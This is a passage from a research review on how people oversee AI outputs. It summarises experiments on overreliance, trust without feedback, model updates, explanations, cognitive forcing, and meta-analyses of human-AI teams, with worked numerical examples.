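| Model's agreement with the majority | Model right, of the 14 cases most people got right | Model right, of the 6 cases most people got wrong | Model's accuracy |
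|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 70% |

Participants then judged ten cases that people tended to be unsure about. All three models now made identical predictions, but participants who had seen the model that always agreed with the majority switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the 40% model, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, and thought it was more accurate and competent.

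Participants relied least on the 40% model, even though it could have helped them most in the first 20 cases, because in each case either the model or the majority was right. The model that always agreed shared all six of the majority's mistakes.

A model's agreement with a reviewer is a good guide to its accuracy only under certain conditions. If the reviewer is always right when she feels sure, the model's accuracy on those cases is the share on which it agrees with her. But if she is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, they agree 74% of the time by the earlier formula for disagreements, so she will underestimate the model's accuracy by six percentage points if she counts every disagreement as its mistake.

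A bias shared by the reviewer and the system leads to the opposite error, too much trust. Suppose a moderator and a classifier both mistake a harmless dialect for abuse. The moderator feels sure about these posts, so she takes each shared mistake as evidence that the classifier works. Even a model's true accuracy on cases where people feel sure may reveal little about its accuracy on harder cases, where they most need help.

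In the second experiment, 466 new participants learned the model's accuracy after the first 20 cases. The accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and the model agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the cases. People now relied on the 80% accurate model more than on the 50% accurate one, by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and earlier agreement had no clear overall effect.

Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had often disagreed with it seemed to rely on it slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these people may have started to doubt themselves. Someone who disagrees half the time with a model that is right 80% of the time must be wrong fairly often.

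Telling reviewers a model's accuracy therefore seems a simple way to correct for shared biases, provided the figure is reliable. A model that gets 16 of 20 cases right could have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%, by a standard 95% confidence interval. The figure also goes out of date if the data change. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had been told their AI was 96% accurate, and most didn't report that it was failing.

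The third experiment tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with a model affects how much they rely on it. Its 402 participants again received no feedback. When people mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if they also felt sure about the cases where they disagreed. When they mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about, confident disagreements made no significant difference. Someone who feels unsure about most cases may therefore keep relying on a model even when she feels sure that it is wrong.

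The evidence for this last result is weaker than for the first two. The groups ended up agreeing with the model to different degrees, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most 8 of the first 12 cases. Dropping people because of how they answered can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. All three experiments also used online workers, and professionals may know better when they are likely to be right.

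### Outcomes that reviewers never see

Many reviewers get feedback on only some of their decisions. A doctor who orders a biopsy after an alarm finds out whether the patient has cancer, but she may never find out if she dismisses the alarm.

Suppose a system raises 100 alarms, of which 54 are real. A doctor acts on 40 and finds that 30 are real. She never learns that 24 of the 60 she dismissed were real too.

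| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor acts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Doctor dismisses (outcome unknown to her) | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

She will think the system is right 30% of the time if she assumes that the dismissed alarms were all false, and 75% of the time if she assumes that they were right as often as the ones she acted on. The true figure is 54%, but her observations are consistent with any figure from 30% to 90%. More cases of the same kind would not narrow the range, because she still would not learn whether the alarms she dismissed were right.

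She can also misjudge her own accuracy. On the first assumption, she was right about 90 of the 100 alarms, 30 that she acted on and 60 that she dismissed. In fact, she was right about 66, which is still more than the 54 she would have got right by acting on every alarm. But if missing a real case is five times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, her 10 unnecessary biopsies and 24 missed cases add up to 10 + 5 × 24 = 130 units of harm, compared with only 46 if she had acted on every alarm. She might go on dismissing alarms for years, believing that she is good at spotting false ones.

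*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a decision-maker assesses whether a case needs action, for example whether a patient needs a biopsy, and a machine gives its own prediction. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She makes what seems to be the best choice for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. When she doesn't act, she sees no outcome, so her belief about the machine stays the same.

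Suppose a better machine catches 90% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine catches 70% and raises false alarms for 20%. The better machine is about 1.29 times (0.9/0.7) as likely to flag a sick patient and half as likely to flag a healthy one. De Véricourt and Gurkan track the logarithm of the odds that the machine in use is the better one, so each outcome adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

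If the machine really is better and 10% of patients are sick, 1,000 patients produce the following evidence:

| Outcome | Patients | Total change in log odds | Seen by a doctor who follows the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 90 | +22.6 | Yes |
| False alarm | 90 | −62.4 | Yes |
| Healthy patient, no alarm | 810 | +95.4 | No |
| Sick patient, no alarm | 10 | −11.0 | No |

All the evidence together would raise the log odds in the machine's favor by about 45, which is overwhelming support. The part the doctor sees lowers them by about 40, because she sees every false alarm but doesn't count the 810 healthy patients the machine correctly did not flag.

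As her trust falls, she begins to rely on her own judgement. She orders biopsies for some patients the machine classifies as healthy, and the results often show that the machine was right. Her trust recovers and she follows the machine again, until its false alarms lower her trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better but the condition is rare enough, her belief about the machine never settles. With the figures above, this happens if no more than about 23% of patients are sick. If the condition is more common, she eventually learns that the machine is better.

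The opposite mistake is possible when the condition is common. Suppose 60% of patients are sick and the machine is the worse one. Among 1,000 patients, it raises 420 correct alarms and 80 false ones, which makes it look better than it is. It also misses 180 sick patients, but a doctor who follows the machine never learns that they were sick. Partly by chance, she may either discover the truth or become permanently convinced that the machine is better. With these figures, the false belief can become permanent if more than about 44% of patients are sick. Below that, she eventually learns that the machine is worse.

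These results show that a person can keep overriding a better machine even if they don't dislike algorithms. The doctor in the model knows her own accuracy, so false beliefs about herself, like those in the 100-alarm example, could only make the problem worse.

However, the result depends on her learning nothing from patients she doesn't biopsy. When 10% of patients are sick, the better machine raises 180 alarms per 1,000 patients and the worse one raises 250, so a doctor who knew these figures could soon tell the machines apart by counting alarms, without further biopsies. In practice, few doctors would know the figures, but many patients who don't get a biopsy come back later with symptoms, which provides some delayed feedback.

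In a 2023 press article about the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, Gurkan calls for people to learn from machines "constantly, not just selectively". One way is to check some dismissed alarms at random. If the doctor in the first example followed up 10 of her 60 dismissed alarms, she would find four real cases on average, with about a 1 in 300 chance of finding none. Random biopsies would be hard to justify, but a repeat scan or a phone call a few months later might be enough.

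### Errors, corrections and trust

Trust can fall sharply after an error and recover slowly. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors caused steep declines in trust that later corrections could partly repair. This pattern can be sensible, even though people who avoid an algorithm after seeing it err may look irrational.

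Suppose a moderator thinks a classifier is equally likely to be 90% or 70% accurate. A 70% accurate classifier is three times as likely to make an error as a 90% accurate one, so after one error the chance that she has the better one drops from 50% to 25%. The better classifier is only about 1.29 times as likely to give a right answer, so it takes more than four right answers to make up for one error. Her reaction would be excessive if she lost much more trust than this, or if she ignored a long record of the classifier's performance.

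People may also learn about a system from corrections, but Kim and colleagues found that correcting a mistake doesn't necessarily make people trust whoever corrected it. Their 157 participants planned a university course schedule with a human adviser. In some groups, the adviser failed to notice an invalid course. The mistake came to light through an AI check that the adviser requested, through automatic AI monitoring of the session, or without AI. Every participant got a valid schedule in the end.

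Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the same adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for having caught the mistake, and the way the AI was involved made no significant difference. The six groups averaged about 26 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also received advice rather than reviewing an AI's decisions. Still, the experiment suggests that people who see a safeguard work may mostly remember the mistake it caught.

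### When an update changes the errors

Even a reviewer who has learned exactly where a model fails may misjudge it after an update, because the new version may be more accurate overall but wrong about different cases.

Suppose a classifier judges 80 ordinary posts and 20 sarcastic ones. The old version gets every ordinary post right and every sarcastic post wrong. A moderator who has learned this accepts its output on ordinary posts and judges the sarcastic ones herself, getting 16 of the 20 right. Then an update fixes the sarcasm problem but introduces errors on 10 ordinary posts, all about football.

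| Situation | Classifier alone | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, moderator knows its errors | 80% | 96% |
| New version, moderator keeps her old habits | 90% | 86% |
| New version, moderator has learned its new errors | 90% | 98% |

The update makes the classifier 10 points more accurate but the final decisions 10 points less accurate. The last row assumes that the moderator judges football posts as well as she judges sarcasm, and that she works out that the errors are now in football posts. If the 10 new errors had no pattern, accepting everything might be the best she could do, and 90% of the final decisions would be right. The final decisions would then be permanently less accurate than they were with the old classifier.

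In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of a compatible update, one that fits users' earlier experience of the system. According to Hatherley's account of their findings, the performance of people working with a model dropped steeply after updates, then eventually returned to its earlier level as they learned how the new version behaved. Bansal and colleagues also found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

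A simple measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example above, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. An update that fixed half the errors on sarcasm and introduced no new ones would also make the classifier 90% accurate, but its compatibility would be 100%. The moderator would still reach 96% accuracy with her old habits, and she could improve by learning which sarcastic posts the classifier now got right.

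Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed penalising new errors during training. In outline, the developer minimises:

ordinary error + λ × error on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily, which may reduce overall accuracy. The researchers found that the method could produce updates that were more compatible but still accurate. The method makes most sense when the old version's strengths are real and reviewers know about them. If dataset shift has changed which answers are right, the developer has to recheck the old version's successes first, or the penalty will preserve answers that are now wrong.

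Hatherley argues that updates also cause what he calls update opacity, where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she sees another patient who is the same in every relevant way, and the system gives a different diagnosis. She can't assume that the newer answer is better, because new training data can make a model less accurate, overall or for a particular group. She has to reconcile the system's two answers with each other as well as with her own judgement.

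If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately on local data, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for identical patients. What she learns about the system's errors at one hospital could mislead her at the other.

Hatherley considers several remedies, including explanations that compare the system before and after an update, continuing reports on how it changes, and compatible updates, but finds that each has serious limits or risks. His argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how often update opacity leads to wrong decisions. But he identifies a real dilemma for organisations. Updates are one of the main remedies for dataset shift, but each one can force reviewers to learn again where the model makes errors.

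How often a model changes may therefore matter as much as how much it changes. Some systems get occasional updates to fix specific problems, while others are retrained continuously on new data. If a classifier changes every two weeks and a moderator needs a month of feedback to learn where it fails, her knowledge of its errors will always be out of date.

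## Do explanations and forced first judgements help reviewers catch errors?

A moderator who can't keep up with a classifier's changing errors might do better to judge each flag by the reasons behind it. If the reason for a flag is clearly bad, she can override it without knowing the classifier's record. Researchers have developed many ways to generate such reasons, which they call explanations. But an explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing.

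Suppose a football fan writes to rival supporters, "We murdered you lot last night and you deserved it," and a classifier flags the post as hate speech. Each of the main kinds of explanation could help or mislead the moderator.

| Kind of explanation | What the moderator sees | How it could expose the error | How it could make the error more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Highlights on "murdered" and "deserved", the words that counted most | "Last night" has no highlight, so the model gave no weight to the hint of a match | The highlights draw her eye to the most violent words |
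| Similar examples | The three training posts that did most to produce the flag | All three are about real attacks, and none is about sport | Next to real threats, the post looks like one |
| Counterfactual | A note that the post would pass with "beat" instead of "murdered" | The flag depends on one word, which is harmless here | It seems sensible to treat "murdered" as worse than "beat" |
| Written reason | "The post celebrates violence against a group" | She asks which group, and realises it is a football team | She has a plausible reading of the post and may not look for another |

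Experiments with text often use feature importance. A widely used program called LIME estimates it by deleting words at random, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. If deleting "murdered" lowers the predicted probability of hate speech from 90% to 30%, but deleting "last night" hardly changes it, LIME gives "murdered" a large weight. These explanations are called post hoc because a separate procedure produces them for a finished model. The alternative is a transparent model, whose calculation is simple enough to show in full.

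### More agreement, right or wrong

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI's recommendations came with explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, and that it would have done better alone than the people did with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

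When an AI is right 87% of the time, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. Suppose an explanation makes them accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's outputs, regardless of whether those outputs are right. On a yes/no task, they gain 8.7 right decisions per 100 and lose 1.3, so their accuracy rises by 7.4 points even if the explanation contains no useful information.

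Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on reviews and 65% on the law-school questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or written reasons.

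On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the most influential words were also highlighted. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but the explanations did not contribute to this. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's obvious mistakes taught people to rely on it less.

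One of the researchers wrote the reasons for the law-school questions, and they did not describe the model. The researcher condensed the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read a competent case for a wrong answer. A modern language model can produce the same kind of text, so this part of the experiment may be more relevant now than it was in 2020.

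When the AI's confidence was below the median, the researchers also had the program highlight evidence for the second most likely answer alongside the first. People agreed less with these uncertain recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Of the 25 review recommendations in the less confident half, 18 were right, so becoming more suspicious of all of them would do more harm than good.

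People still liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those shown these two-sided highlights, chosen by a person, found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only the AI's confidence. An organisation that asked its reviewers whether explanations helped could therefore easily get the wrong answer.

The model in this experiment is obsolete, but the researchers set its accuracy by choosing the examples, so the result is mainly about people. In Benk and Miller's 2026 word-puzzle experiment, described earlier, adding an explanation to a recommendation did not significantly change accuracy either.

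### The apartment with three bathrooms

An explanation can show people exactly how a model works instead of highlighting a few words. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of explanation in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw this formula and others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments.

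The first experiment, with 1,250 people, ended with an apartment the researchers had invented, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked this out.

Yet people who saw the formula corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't, even though those shown the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, people shown the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although following it exactly would have improved their estimates. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

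Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In another experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The message led people to correct the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference for those who got it. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse, as before.

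The formula also did no detectable harm in an experiment where about 1,000 people priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model. Perhaps they noticed the strange layout because they had nothing else to look at. But in the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction, and that guess stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. Here they saw their own first estimate instead. A high guess may have pulled people's prices up in the earlier experiments, so the improvement may not be due to deciding first.

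Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the formula overvalued bathrooms. A developer or auditor with a few hours to study a model's formula can predict where the model will fail, even if a reviewer with a minute per case can't.

### When checking is cheap

In some tasks, an explanation can prove that an output is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes with four possible exits, only one connected to the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

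In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a large maze by eye.

A second study showed the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a coloured line, so people had to trace it through the maze themselves. The list did not reduce overreliance compared with showing the recommendation alone.

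In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong maze exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. About a quarter of the recommended exits were wrong, so checking them perfectly could add at most about 12.5 cents per maze, on average, at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. A simple version of that choice is to check an output when:

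*q* × *r* × *B* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, *r* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *B* is the benefit of catching it, and *C* is the effort the check takes. An explanation can encourage checking by lowering *C* or raising *r*, and the highlighted route did both.

This accounts for most of the conflicting results. In the beer review task, checking the highlighted words required reading the review, which was the task itself, so the explanation saved no effort. The highlights also couldn't settle whether a review was positive, since negative reviews often contain a few kind words. In the apartment task, the formula gave people more to read without making the strange layout easier to notice, while the warning pointed it out. Explanations therefore reduce overreliance when they make an error much easier to find than it would be by doing the task alone,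 and when a wrong output comes with a visibly faulty explanation.

The second part of this condition is hard to meet. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their explanations so that every wrong maze exit came with a route that crossed a wall. In an exploratory study, they also turned the line blue from the point where it crossed, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But software that can detect such a mistake could avoid making it. Few real tasks have errors as easy to see as a line crossing a wall, and an explanation for a wrong diagnosis can look as good as one for a correct diagnosis.

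Some explanations may still help reviewers catch certain errors. A hospital system that recommends a drug could show the line in the patient's record that supports its choice, and a doctor could check in seconds whether the line is about the right patient and the right year. She would catch a misread record this way, but not a bad recommendation based on an accurate quotation.

### Cues that nobody suspects

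Models sometimes learn to use spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a model can do well until the hospital changes its scanners, so finding the cue early could prevent a failure.

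The researchers planted cues to see whether explanations would reveal them. In one test, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age from the images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other models learned to use a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

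Researchers tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps show which parts of an image affected the output. Concept methods measure how strongly the model's answers depend on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the output.

The researchers could find the tag if they already suspected it. Heat maps of tagged X-rays highlighted it, and the concept method detected it when the researchers tested for it by name. Both methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Heat maps also produced false alarms, because they partly highlighted the tag even for a sound model that didn't use it.

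The harder test used only X-rays without the tag, to simulate a case where nobody knows that the tag matters. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the only possible clue was some other difference between the faulty and sound models' maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two sets of maps averaged between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. By the researchers' rule of thumb, scores below 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so most of the maps did change. But a person would need a sound copy of the model to see the difference, and would still have to work out what it meant.

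Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Median rating of the faulty classifier | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 3 | 2 |
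| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but a score of 3 is not a clear rejection. Only people who knew about possible cues and had the concept method clearly rejected the faulty model. The participants were judging a whole model, as a developer would before releasing it. A reviewer who sees one output at a time is probably less likely to notice a pattern.

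*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. A reviewer would still have to notice any trace of the cue in the explanation.

Whether heat maps help also depends on the kind of shift. Suppose a hospital starts putting the tag on every X-ray, including those of adults. The faulty model will classify many adults as children, and a heat map with a bright patch over the tag could help a radiologist see why. If the hospital instead stops using the tag, the model loses the cue it relied on and may misclassify children. With no tag to highlight, the heat maps give the radiologist no direct clue to the fault.

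### Making people think first

An explanation can't help reviewers who don't read it, which is one reason to try cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

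In one version, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence, or worked without AI.

| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
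|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance. But when the AI was wrong, people were still right far less often than those who had no AI. In 100 decisions, the published averages imply that people gained roughly five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. Forcing would be more useful if the AI were wrong more often, or if following a wrong output did more damage than rejecting a right one.

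The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. In the version with the button, people who never clicked it had no suggestion to follow, which could explain some of the drop in overreliance.

Participants rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but not as more mentally demanding. They also trusted and liked it slightly less, though these differences were not significant. The participants who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong, so an organisation that chose the design its reviewers liked best might choose the one that let the most errors through.

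For a working reviewer, time may be the bigger problem. A 30-second delay on each post would take up three hours and 20 minutes of the day for a moderator who handles 400 posts. She could read the post during the delay, but in obvious cases she would just be waiting.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people high and low on this trait pick the right ingredient. But the share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people high on the trait. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

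Later evidence on deciding first is less encouraging. In the 2026 heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors and medical students who decided first were no better at resisting a failing AI. Reviewers who decide first still need some way to find out whether their judgement is better than the AI's, and this may have been easier in the meal experiment. There, the AI's mistakes came from overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. A doctor who had heard a murmur could check the AI's verdict only against what she had heard.

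### Debugging as training

Practice at finding an AI's mistakes might help reviewers catch them later. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI highlighted ten influential words in each review. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

After ten reviews, 177 participants had a training session in debugging, which means finding and fixing faults. They examined eight more reviews, corrected any highlights they thought were misleading, and said whether the AI was right. They then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. Everyone finished with another ten reviews.

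The training did not work. Trained participants were right 67% of the time before it and 63% after. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before the training and 28% after, although the AI judged about 80% of the reviews correctly in both rounds. They also got no better at estimating the AI's accuracy. Across all the groups, people thought it had been correct about 5.8 times out of ten.

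He and colleagues think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. Reliance seemed to fall most among those who saw its worst mistakes first, but the order of the cases made no significant difference. Changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between trained and untrained participants, so the training may not have caused the decline. The session took 51 minutes on average, and some people were probably tired.

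The choice of training cases could also have misled people. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong about half of them, because eight cases with the usual error rate would have contained only one or two mistakes, too few to learn much from. But they didn't reveal the AI's usual accuracy, so someone who took the training cases as typical would reasonably trust it less afterwards. Trainers could keep the extra mistakes and tell people the AI's real accuracy, since people in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiments adjusted their reliance when they learned how accurate a model had been.

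## Does a human reviewer make the final decisions better?

Explaining an AI's outputs or requiring people to give their own answer first changed how readily they accepted those outputs, but seldom made the final decisions more accurate overall. Individual experiments conflict on whether ordinary human review improves decisions at all, so researchers have also pooled results from many experiments.

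### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

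Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. Leaving out a small correction for small samples, the formula is:

*g* = (average of the combination − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

A positive *g* means the combination did better. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination was 2.3 points less accurate.

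| People with AI, compared with... | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

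One study in the collection shows both patterns. It used the same design for each task, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This fits the idea that a reviewer needs some information or skill that the model lacks.

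The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace, because nearly 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The kind of task explained some of this variation: *g* was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was not statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination of people and AI. If the two are about equally good, which one scores higher in an experiment is due to chance, so using the higher score as the baseline sets it too high.

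Few of these experiments involved generative AI, but the same researchers later analysed only experiments that did. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

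AI agents did nearly all the work for the new analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent from a different developer checked another 30 and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but two AI systems can make the same mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 results is still reassuring, because almost none of the studies overlap.

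The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis links them to larger gains over people working alone. As in the early studies of explanations, those gains may come simply from people agreeing more often with an AI that performs better than they do. The 2026 analysis also links better results to dividing a task between person and AI, instead of having both do all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

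### When people may adjust the output

Some of the harm comes from people changing outputs that were nearly right. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions. Participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Depending on the condition, the chosen recommendation either became the final prediction or could be adjusted first.

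Sele and Chugunova report that participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and that this preference was 7 percentage points stronger when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. Participants also stayed closer to the algorithm's recommendations than to the human ones. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and allowing adjustments made the decisions less accurate.

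It matters which recommendations people adjust, because adding 5 units improves a forecast that is 20 units too low but worsens one that is only 2 units too low. Someone who mostly adjusts forecasts that are already good can reduce their error only slightly but can increase it a lot.

In the earlier maths-test experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust a model's predictions improved accuracy. People who didn't use the model relied on their own predictions, which were worse, so persuading them to use it helped a lot. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so persuading people to use the algorithm gained nothing, and their adjustments still reduced accuracy. A forum whose moderators would otherwise ignore a good classifier might therefore benefit from letting them edit its scores, while a forum that could let the classifier decide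 might not.

In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova write that the balance probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the person is, and whether the person can examine the information behind a recommendation. Their participants made predictions online, so the experiment is weak evidence about a specialist who can consult a patient's file.

### Radiologists and a better algorithm

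In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities for each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as lab results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI had only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used diagnoses from five specialists in chest radiology as the correct answers.

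By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of both would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' assessments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. The clinical history brought the radiologists' probability estimates 4% closer to the specialists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions didn't improve these estimates on average, even though the radiologists adjusted them towards the AI's.

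That average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. They also did better with it when they were unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

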